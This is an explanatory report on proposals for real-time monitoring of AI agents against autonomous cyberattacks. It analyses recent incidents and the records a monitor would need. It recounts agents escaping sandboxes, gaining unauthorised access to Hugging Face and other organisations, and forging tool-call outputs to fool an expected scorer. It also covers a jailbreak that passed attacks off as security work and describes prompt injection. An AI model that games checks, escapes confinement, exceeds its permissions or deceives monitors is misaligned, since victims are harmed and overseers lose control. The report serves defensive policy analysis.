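# Real-time monitoring of AI agents as a joint safeguard against autonomous cyberattacks

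## The proposal and the terms needed to follow it

Real-time monitoring of AI agents means reading what an agent does as it happens, early enough for someone to step in before harm follows. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools to take actions toward a goal, instead of only answering questions. Companies use agents to write and run programs, search databases, fill in web forms and send messages. An agent with those abilities can also break into other people's computers, and in 2025 and 2026 several did, some of them without being told to. In September 2026, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that Craig Mundie, once Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, was proposing that the United States and China monitor agents' activity in real time, under a joint framework, to prevent cyberattacks.

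### What Mundie proposed

Almost nothing else about the proposal is public. These details come second-hand from TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, which describes the idea in two sentences. Nikkei's sources were anonymous, and TNW had not independently verified their account.

According to TNW, Mundie was acting on his own behalf, not for the Trump administration. But he co-chairs an unofficial channel between the United States and China that both governments had relied on for months. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, citing The Wall Street Journal, mentions exchanges between Mundie and counterparts from Tsinghua University and major AI companies. Participants said the talks covered the safety of the most advanced models, technical guardrails and strategic stability between the two powers.

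The proposal also continues Mundie's earlier arguments. He wrote the book *Genesis* with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, and in Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025) he wanted industry and governments to reach a treaty-like agreement on the use of AI. The columnist Thomas Friedman, who calls Mundie his AI adviser, relied heavily on his thinking in The New York Times' *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, which urges the two countries to cooperate on AI. In another Friedman column, The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, Mundie notes that the two countries have planted malware in each other's systems and stolen each other's information for years. Ratopati's *The Urgent Need for US-China Cooperation on Super-Intelligent AI Security* explains the urgency. Mundie and Friedman expect malicious actors to acquire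 the same capabilities unless the two countries act together.

The published account does not specify which agents the two countries would monitor, or whether companies, governments or some joint body would do the monitoring. It also does not define what would count as an attack or explain what would happen after an alarm. It is unclear whether the scheme would cover agents that belong to the two countries' own intelligence services. The phrase "monitoring agentic AI activity" could mean reading agents' records at the companies that run them, or scanning networks for traffic that looks like the work of agents, which is a very different task.

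The US government had its own idea, which is easy to confuse with Mundie's. Laurie Chen reported for Reuters on 4 September that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. The version in GDN Online, *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, adds that American and Chinese AI laboratories would "police themselves" and share information that helps prevent such attacks. Under that plan, each company would monitor its own agents. Mundie's "joint framework" may involve more than this, or it may be much the same plan with some common rules added.

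One reason to monitor jointly is that a government under attack needs to know whether the attack is an accident. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, argued in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that if an American agent hacks a Chinese website, or the reverse, each side needs some way to convince the other that the agent acted on its own and that no official ordered it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the same point, saying that mistrust leaves each side guessing whether a model has gone wrong or a government has attacked. Records of what the agent did would be evidence on that question. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026) recounts that Trump and Xi agreed in September to create an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. That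 channel would carry only the warning, not those records.

### An agent at work

Suppose a health charity wants a table of what the government spent on medicines in each of the past ten years. An employee types the request into an agent product and goes to lunch. The charity is the deployer, the person or organisation that sets the agent to work. The provider is the AI company that runs the agent's language model on its computers and answers requests to the model.

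The model only takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a web page. A separate program, the harness, passes it the employee's request and a list of available tools. The model might then output a short instruction to open the health ministry's statistics page. This is a tool call, a single request for an action outside the model. The harness opens the page and sends its contents back to the model, which may then output a call to fetch a spreadsheet, and after that a small program to add up the columns. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a finished table. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes the same loop as planning, choosing a tool, executing the action and evaluating the outcome. An agent can chain dozens of actions this way with no human input.

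The trace is the ordered record of the whole run, with its instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results. A monitor reads the agent's activity and flags or stops what looks harmful. It can be a simple program, a second language model, or a person.

The parties in this example see different things. The provider receives everything that the harness sends to the model. The charity can see the trace too, if its product keeps one. The ministry sees a visitor requesting pages and may not know that the visitor is an agent. If the charity instead downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and runs it on its own computers, the charity is both provider and deployer, and no AI company receives the requests.

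One deployer can also have many agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak count more than 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. They count about 17,000 people behind those accounts, an average of nearly ninety agents per person.

### Three ways an agent comes to attack

In an autonomous cyberattack, an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computer systems or damages them, choosing and carrying out most of the steps itself. This can happen because a person directs the agent to attack, the agent exceeds its task, or an outsider hijacks it.

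Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed the best-known directed attack in November 2025. It judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. As Csernatoni and Pawlak recount it, the attackers got past Claude's safety training by presenting it as a legitimate security tool, then had it find weaknesses, write the code to exploit them, enter the systems and extract data. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the operation without human guidance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* stresses that human hackers monitored the agents' work, so the attack was not entirely autonomous. "Most of the steps" is therefore a better threshold than all of them, which would exclude this case.

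An agent exceeds its task when the deployer asks for something harmless and the agent takes a forbidden route to it. The charity's table resembles a real case in which an OpenAI agent, assigned to synthesise public data on medical spending, gained access to the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Chetan Arora, a software specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that when one route was blocked, the agent tried another. The intrusion by OpenAI agents into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 is another example. Arora calls the limit that such an agent crosses the "delegated-autonomy boundary", the point at which its actions exceed the authority it was given. Csernatoni and Pawlak attribute this behaviour to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for succeeding at tasks. In their view, this produces systems that pursue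 success regardless of the means. They cite work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which agents with flexible tools exploited loopholes and gamed the checks on them.

A language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text, so a stranger can try to hijack an agent by hiding an order in a document, which the model may treat as part of its job. This is called prompt injection. If the charity's agent can also read the donor list, a line hidden on a web page might direct it to email that list to an outside address. The stranger doesn't need to break into anything, because the agent uses permissions that the deployer gave it. The security researcher Simon Willison, whom Csernatoni and Pawlak quote, calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private information, takes in material from the open internet and can send messages out.

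The distinction matters for monitoring because it determines who will help. In a directed attack, the deployer is the attacker and will hide the trace if possible, so a warning is most likely to come from the provider. When an agent exceeds its task, the provider and the deployer both have reason to stop it. In a hijacking, the deployer is a victim, and the attacker may not have an account with anyone who holds the records.

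### What monitoring is not

Testing before release can show a government what a model is able to do, but not what any one copy of it is doing at a given moment. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that the model solved expert-level challenges 73 percent of the time. It was also the first to complete a simulated network intrusion of thirty-two steps, though it struggled against a hardened and actively defended environment. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that an agent's behaviour varies with its context and changes as it acquires tools, so a system that passes an assessment today may be less safe in another setting next month.

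Confinement means that a developer runs the agent in a closed environment, with no internet access or only a few permitted connections. If the environment is secure, it restricts the agent whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* covers a post in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, treats monitoring and confinement as separate safeguards. He wants systems with behaviour that people can observe, limits that they can test and actions that they can contain. He also wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that a human can read. The two safeguards support each other, since confinement slows an agent down, which may give a monitor time to catch it, and a monitor can detect that confinement has failed.

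Network intrusion detection is older than either and monitors activity on the defender's side. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, describes it in WYSO's *Defining global leadership in AI at Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Software collects large amounts of data from a network, such as a power system's, and identifies unusual activity, which is often the first sign of an intruder. She expects AI to make this far more effective. But the defender can see only the activity that reaches its own network, while the trace would also show the agent's instructions and any other targets it tried first. However, a network detector needs nobody else's cooperation, and it works the same way whether the intruder is a person, a commercial agent or an open-weight model running on private hardware.

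Real-time monitoring is different from reviewing logs later. The Indian Express defines monitoring as watching what an agent does while it acts, rather than checking the result afterwards. The strictest form is the "per-action" monitor described by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A second AI system reads each action the agent proposes before the harness carries it out. If the action looks harmful, the monitor pauses the run and refers the matter to a person. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity is at the other extreme. It covers 50 petabytes of data at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day. Such a review can establish whom the agents harmed and help improve the next monitor, but it happens too late to prevent that harm.

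Between these extremes, a monitor might read traces a minute or an hour late. This should count as real time if the alarm comes while someone can still prevent the harm, so the acceptable delay depends on the attack. An hour's delay is harmless if the agent needs a day to get in, but too long if it needs ten minutes.

### A separate case from Europe

Others besides Mundie have proposed the idea. According to AFP, Xi Jinping called in the summer of 2026 for more "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Csernatoni and Pawlak published the fullest argument on 6 July 2026, two months before the Nikkei report, under a standfirst saying that the European Union needs "a real-time monitoring strategy".

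The proposal's premise is that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not a security measure, because a determined attacker was able to talk Claude into an espionage campaign. An organisation that deploys a model therefore cannot rely on the developer's assurances. According to the proposal, EU law still relies mostly on them. The AI Act of 2024 and the Cybersecurity Package of 2026, on this reading, largely concern whether a product met certain standards when it entered the market, and guard against insecure components, foreign suppliers and attacks from outside. An agent works inside the organisation with its permission, so the danger is that someone will misdirect a trusted system. Conventional security tools look for discrete suspicious events and can miss a failure that builds up slowly over many sessions.

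One of their examples is a bug that Microsoft confirmed in February 2026. For weeks, its Copilot assistant had summarised confidential emails despite labels and rules that customers had set to prevent this. The case supports the claim that controls made for ordinary software can fail with an AI assistant. It is weaker evidence for monitoring, because the cause was a coding error, and a monitor would have caught it only if someone had specified which emails were off limits.

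Under the proposal, deployers would monitor agents as they run, log their actions, limit what they may access, report serious failures and keep a means of suspending an agent whose behaviour changes. Reports of unusual agent behaviour would go through shared channels to national incident-response teams and industry groups, with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in the lead. Authorities would also oversee the services an attacking agent depends on, such as access to models, cloud computing, hosting and payment, and settle which legal power allows someone to cut off a hostile user.

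Unlike Mundie's proposal, which would join two rival states to stop attacks that may cross a border, the European scheme is domestic and would legally require organisations to monitor the agents they deploy. Csernatoni and Pawlak acknowledge a weakness in the scheme: the AI Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes, where some of the most capable attacking agents may appear. Neither proposal comes with evidence that a monitor can detect an attack in time. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the existing rules leave a gap, but this does not show that monitoring would fill it.

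### The argument in seven premises

Joint monitoring can prevent attacks only if several premises are all true. This report reconstructs them from what any such scheme would have to accomplish; the list is not Mundie's own. It starts with the need for monitoring, then turns to what it takes to stop a single agent, and ends with what it takes to cover many agents in more than one country. If a premise holds for only some agents, the scheme covers fewer agents but still has some value.

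1. Agents can attack with little human help, and faster than defenders respond. If people still had to guide every step, or if defenders kept pace, existing defences might be enough.

2. The agents' steps leave readable records. A trace has to exist, to include the steps that matter, and to be out of reach of anyone who would alter it, the agent included.

3. The records reveal an attack before the harm. The monitor must tell an attack from ordinary work while the attack is still under way. Two measures describe how well it does so: the false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real.

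4. Someone can act in that time. The action might be to block a single tool call, pause the agent, withdraw its access to a system or call in a person with the authority to decide.

5. Investigators can trace the action to a party whom someone can compel to stop. This is attribution, the work of establishing which agent, account, person or state is behind an action. An agent identifier would help, a credential that an agent presents so that others can tell which agent it is and who answers for it.

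6. The dangerous agents run where a cooperating party can watch them. That party could be a provider, a deployer, or a company that rents out the computers.

7. Companies and states will share what they see. A warning has to travel from whoever notices the attack to whoever can stop it, including when the two are commercial competitors or rival governments.

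## Recent incidents: who noticed, and how late

The first premise is that agents can attack with little human help, and faster than defenders respond. Between November 2025 and October 2026, companies and governments disclosed enough cases to test it. The delay in each case is the time from the first known unauthorised action until somebody noticed. What the agents' own operator knew also matters, because an operator may notice odd behaviour without recognising an attack. Staff at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission almost eight weeks before they learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

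### A campaign that the provider caught

The AI provider, Anthropic, seems to have been the first to notice the espionage campaign it attributed to GTG-1002, its label for a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

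People chose the targets and built the software that split each attack into small tasks for separate copies of Claude. After that, they mostly gave approvals, such as whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and getting in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. When Claude copied a database, it worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. At the busiest times, Claude carried out several operations per second, far more than a person could direct one by one.

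Claude also claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the models of 2025.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers had hidden it for a time by pretending to do legitimate security work, and each small task looked harmless. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and authorities.

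Anthropic did not publish when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can calculate how late the detection was. It also did not report whether any victim had already noticed something. Some of the damage probably outlasted the response, since the evidence suggests that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning an account stops the agent but leaves open any back door it has already installed in a victim's network.

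### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is much better documented. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own study of the agents, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.

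Nobody directed this attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent gets a description of a flaw in a program and must turn it into a working break-in. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, since they would have hidden what the models could do. It confined the agents to sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could all reach a shared store of software packages called Artifactory. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were tasks that no model had solved, and some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks started looking for other ways to pass.

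Agents had already learned to misuse Artifactory during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More notes followed, and agents came to use Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI reports no shutdown at that point.

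On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Heavy traffic from the agents caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July, which led to another alarm on 5 July. This time responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials (passwords and digital keys) and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. A rebuilt version went online early on 6 July, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents had found another way onto the internet.

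Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs during these weeks. "Failed to act on" fits better, because on 27 June the alarm worked and the responders correctly identified the cause within their own systems, but they let the test continue. OpenAI adds that even on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance.

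### The victim noticed first

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to a new message board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, agents made a Hugging Face server disclose internal secrets by uploading a dataset built for that purpose. By 16:07 they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

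Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through security signals from its network, and a combination of those signals revealed the attack. This defender-side monitoring had no access to the agents' traces. Wijk and colleagues note that Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, two to three days after the first known disclosure of its secrets. The attack had run over a weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests some of the delay came between the alarm and the response.

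When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who the attacker was, or whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI recognised its own role, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI held the agents' transcripts but did not know the agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI security tool raised an alarm about a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that agents had used for storage. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke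 the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. The exchange took place nine days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's secrets.

The attack on OpenAI's own systems also shows how much an agent can do after an alarm. At 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alarm, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including some that belonged to the security tool that had raised the alarm. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm.

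Almost everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw, and when, comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved, and the terms of their study excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the period they reviewed was 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it formally began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later, so they could not check what staff noticed in May. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that it had failed to act on, so this part of its account is fairly credible.

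OpenAI has since expanded a monitor that reads agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It also claims that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim needs more caution, because OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. Even if the claim is right, the alert might not have been enough, since an alarm on 27 June was not.

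### What the agents were after

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few agents acted as coordinators. One of them handed out hundreds of tasks, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

OpenAI describes the agents' aim as cheating by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues infer a more specific motive from the agents' messages and reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But the paper describing ExploitGym, which they had read, led them to expect that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by a shortcut. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked,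 but OpenAI had never set up the transcript check.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to study more than a thousand very long transcripts. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their exact counts may be off. The motive is more certain, because the agents in the transcripts discussed it openly and at length. It would have been hard to predict from the task, since nothing in an instruction to exploit a flaw in some program suggests Hugging Face as a target.

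Agents also forged their own records because they expected a scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7 percent, contain clear signs of a faked tool call. The agents had replaced part of the system that carries out commands, so they could appear to run one command while running another. In one trial, the transcript contains a command to print "REAL", but the result reads "SPOOFTEST".

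The forgeries that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the preparations remained visible in the transcripts. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned fooling the automated scorer, not people. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that an agent had erased earlier entries, but they could not rule out that they had missed larger forgeries.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found forged outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI means that the logs correctly recorded the text going into and out of the model, but a monitor reading those logs would still see a command that never ran.

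### Break-ins that surfaced in later reviews

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had hacked three organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*, which cites the Associated Press. The company found the incidents, the earliest from April, when it reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs. It said the models used "basic techniques".

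Two of the three organisations had not detected anything, which implies that the third had. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins about three months after the earliest ones, though it may have discovered them somewhat before then. In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported a similar case in which Google's Gemini model reached the internet during a test of its hacking abilities and broke into three companies.

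The Medicare case began with an ordinary data task, not a hacking test. The OpenAI agent gained access in June 2026, the break-in was discovered in August, and the victim was notified in September. This order suggests that OpenAI discovered the break-in, because a victim that had found it would not have needed to be notified. The case appears to be the one that The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems* describes as an attack on an Australian government statistics portal.

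A better monitor might have shortened the two months before discovery. The month between discovery and notice is a separate problem, because someone still had to tell the people affected.

In another reported case, agents ran a German wiki for two months. The case shows that agents can sustain an activity for that long, but it doesn't show how quickly people detect intrusions. Someone could have noticed in the first week and let the agents continue, or found out only after the activity ended. Running a wiki is also not an attack unless the agents gained unauthorised access to do it.

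In India, the victims did not notice the break-ins at all. On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that responds to cyberattacks, issued a critical advisory about AI agents. According to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), several AI providers had told the agency that models they were testing had broken into working systems in India. The models got in with credentials that the organisations had left exposed in application settings, public code and cloud accounts. They then opened business files, some of which were confidential or contained personal data.

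According to most reports of the advisory, none of the organisations had detected the access themselves, and it came to light only after the providers reviewed their own records. *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026) says instead that "most" of them had not detected it. Hindustan Times quotes CERT-In as writing that the organisations "could not detect the unauthorised access on their own", which suggests that none of them had.

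They might have missed it because a valid credential can open a system without setting off any alarm, as Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis told Aryan. To the organisation's software, the agent looks like an authorised user. Acronis sells security products, so Chhabra has an interest in the warning, but it fits the methods CERT-In described.

CERT-In also found criminals using freely available AI hacking tools against Indian organisations. People chose to launch these attacks, and CERT-In discovered them through forensic work and its own searches for threats. The Indian Express reports that the tools shortened one campaign from days to a few hours.

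### The delays side by side

The table treats the takeover of Artifactory separately from the attack on Hugging Face, because different people noticed each one.

| Case | Date | Actor | First to notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | 2025; start date unpublished | Claude agents directed by a state-sponsored group | Apparently Anthropic, the provider | Unknown |
| Takeover of Artifactory at OpenAI | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI agents under test | OpenAI | One day to an alarm; nine days until staff found the administrator-level break-in |
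| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI agents under test | Hugging Face, the victim | Two to three days at most; nine days for OpenAI |
| Three organisations hacked in Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Claude models under test | Anthropic for at least two; the third victim had detected activity | Up to about three months |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | An OpenAI agent | Probably OpenAI | About two months, then another month until notice |
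| German wiki | Unknown | Agents; operator unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the activity lasted two months |
| Indian organisations | Unpublished | Models under test at unnamed providers | The providers | Unknown |

The rows may overlap. CERT-In did not name the providers that came forward, and Anthropic and Google did not disclose where their victims were, so some of the Indian organisations could be among the companies that Anthropic or Google had already counted.

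### How far the cases support the premise

The table lists providers as the first to notice in most cases, partly because of how the cases became public. A provider can disclose only what its own records contain, and when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, there may be no provider to disclose anything. Cases that neither the victim nor the provider noticed are missing. The table therefore can't show how often agents attack or how long it typically takes for someone to notice.

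Successful monitoring is probably underrepresented too. A provider that blocks an attack at its first step has little to announce and may not want to reveal how it did so. GTG-1002 is a documented success, although monitoring caught it only after some break-ins. Anthropic's later misuse reports likely contain others. A catalogue of security research lists 37 group codes under Anthropic's September 2026 report, but a code alone does not show that the group used agents or that Anthropic stopped it in time.

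Several cases also come from tests that removed the protections customers normally have. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is a good reason not to treat the July attack as a forecast of ordinary use. But OpenAI made the measurement itself, and even a very low rate could still produce many incidents over a large number of runs.

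With those limits, the first half of the premise is well supported. GTG-1002 needed only occasional human approval, and nobody told the OpenAI agents to attack Hugging Face. Even a few unrepresentative cases are enough to show that something is possible, provided they are real.

The claim about speed also holds in the cases where the timing is known. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, while the company took two to three days to cut them off. At OpenAI, the agents were still stealing secrets hours after the alarm. In India, though, the defenders' weakness mattered at least as much as the attackers' speed. CERT-In found that agents exploited conventional weaknesses "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale" than people do. Sandeep Shukla, who directs the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, told The Indian Express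 that the lesson was about "our organisations failing to do their job". Removing an exposed password would have closed that way in, no matter how fast the agent was.

The premise is therefore a reason to want earlier warnings, but they would help some organisations more than others. The Indian organisations had no alarm, so a prompt message from a provider could have helped them a great deal. OpenAI's responders already had an alarm on 27 June, had traced it to a particular test, and could have stopped that test.

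## What a record of an agent's actions contains

The second premise is that an agent's steps leave readable records that the agent cannot alter. Software can record those steps at the provider, in the harness, in the operating system of the computer where the agent works, and on the network. Each record has gaps that another can fill, and the four records often belong to different organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. By that definition, an agent's monitorability is limited by the records that reach its monitor.

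### Four recording points

The provider's record can contain the deployer's instructions, everything the model wrote and the results of earlier tool calls. It can also contain the model's written reasoning, which some providers show customers only in summary. But apart from the model's output, the provider has only what the harness sends. If a tool call starts a program that runs for an hour, the provider may receive only the line the program printed at the end.

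The harness's record contains each tool call, its settings, its result and the time. It can also include events that never reach the provider, such as an employee clicking "approve". Either the deployer or the company that sold it the product usually holds this record. But the record contains nothing smaller than a single action. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for observing agents from outside, gives the example of an agent whose record contains the command that started a helper script, but not the files the script read. The paper adds that such a record is good evidence only as long as the agent cooperates, because the record holds what the agent reports about itself.

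The kernel, the core of a computer's operating system, handles every request to start a program, open a file or make a connection, so a recorder placed there captures what the helper script did. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports a claim by the security company Sysdig that the kernel registers about seven processes (running programs) for every action in an agent's own log. This is an early result from a product Sysdig sells, and the figure probably varies a lot with the kind of work. The kernel's record doesn't include the purpose of an action. For example, it can show that a program opened a password file, but not whether anyone had asked for that. Many systems also record file access only if an administrator has already turned this on. The record is held by whoever runs the computer, who may be the deployer, a cloud company or the provider.

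Firewalls and similar network equipment can record which address connected to which, when, and how much data passed. Encryption usually hides the content. These records omit anything the agent does within one computer, a gap Sysdig also points out in tools that watch only the network. The organisation that runs the network holds the records, and if a connection leads to another organisation, that organisation can keep its own.

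A developer can build recording into the agent's software or capture activity as it crosses a boundary, such as the one between a program and the kernel. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, calls these approaches integrated instrumentation and boundary interception. Built-in recording captures the agent's task and reasoning better, but interception is harder for the agent to influence.

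### One password in four records

Suppose the health charity's agent cannot find the medicine spending for 2019 and guesses that an archive computer has it. The agent has no permission to use that computer. It finds a file called backup.conf, reads the password stored there, and logs in to the archive over SSH, a standard method of encrypted remote login. The table uses invented names, times and addresses to show what each record could contain.

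| Field | Provider | Harness | Operating system | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of login | 10:02:14, when the model wrote the command | 10:02:15, when the harness ran it | 10:02:15, when the SSH program started | 10:02:15, when the connection opened |
| Who acted | The charity's customer account | Session 88 | User "reports", process 4127 | Address 10.0.0.5 |
| Task | The employee's request | The employee's request | None | None |
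| Reason | "The archive may have the 2019 figures" | The same, if the provider passes it on | None | None |
| Reading the password | The command, then the file's text, including the password | The command and the file's text | A program opened backup.conf | None |
| Logging in | The command and the archive's reply | The command and the archive's reply | The SSH program connected to 10.0.0.12 | 10.0.0.5 connected to 10.0.0.12 on port 22, the usual port for SSH |
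| Permission | Only what the instructions mention | Any approval that the product asked for | The file's settings allowed user "reports" to open it | A firewall rule allowed the connection |
| Holder | The AI company | The charity or its software supplier | Whoever runs the computer | Whoever runs the network |

The archive computer's operating system would also record a successful login by the account "backup" from 10.0.0.5 in its log. That entry looks ordinary unless someone knows that the backup program runs only at night. The Indian organisations that missed their break-ins were in a similar position.

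If the agent writes a script that reads the file and logs in, then runs it with a single tool call, the harness may record only "run fetch.py" and the result "done". The provider still has the script's text, because the model wrote it. If the agent had downloaded the script instead, the provider and the harness might have no copy of its text. The kernel's record would include the file access and the connection in every case.

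An investigator who has all four records must still match them to one another. The records directly link process 4127 to session 88 only if the harness recorded the process number when it started the program. Otherwise, the investigator has to compare times. That is probably enough when one agent is running on the computer, but it is much less reliable when a hundred agents share the computer and several of them open connections in the same second.

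### What a useful record needs

Most of the table's gaps concern who acted and with what authority. Zinner (2026), in *The Agent Runtime Has to Become Inspectable*, imagines an engineer whose customer asks who approved an agent's action. She can open the trace and find every model call and tool call, but no approval, because nobody built the system to record one. After the run, that information no longer exists. A record needs at least six things if it is to help people answer such questions and stop attacks.

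- The time of each call and of its result, from clocks that agree across machines.
- The identity of the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks for a lasting identifier for each running copy, since a hundred copies of one model would otherwise share a name.
- The task, in the deployer's words, with any later changes to it.
- The agent's permissions at that moment. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry for one tool call that includes the session, the user, the agent's plan, the permission it used and the version of the policy that allowed it. An investigator could then search for calls that used a particular permission after the agent had changed its plan.
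- Human approvals. A security standard from OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, requires the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports.
- Links between parent and child agents. In the format that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes, every task has its own number, the number of the task that called it, and a number for the whole job.

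The last item lets an investigator trace an action back to the original request. If the charity's agent had started a second agent to fetch the 2019 figures, the login would appear under the second agent's name. The investigator could use the parent's number to find the first agent and then the employee's request, which did not mention the archive.

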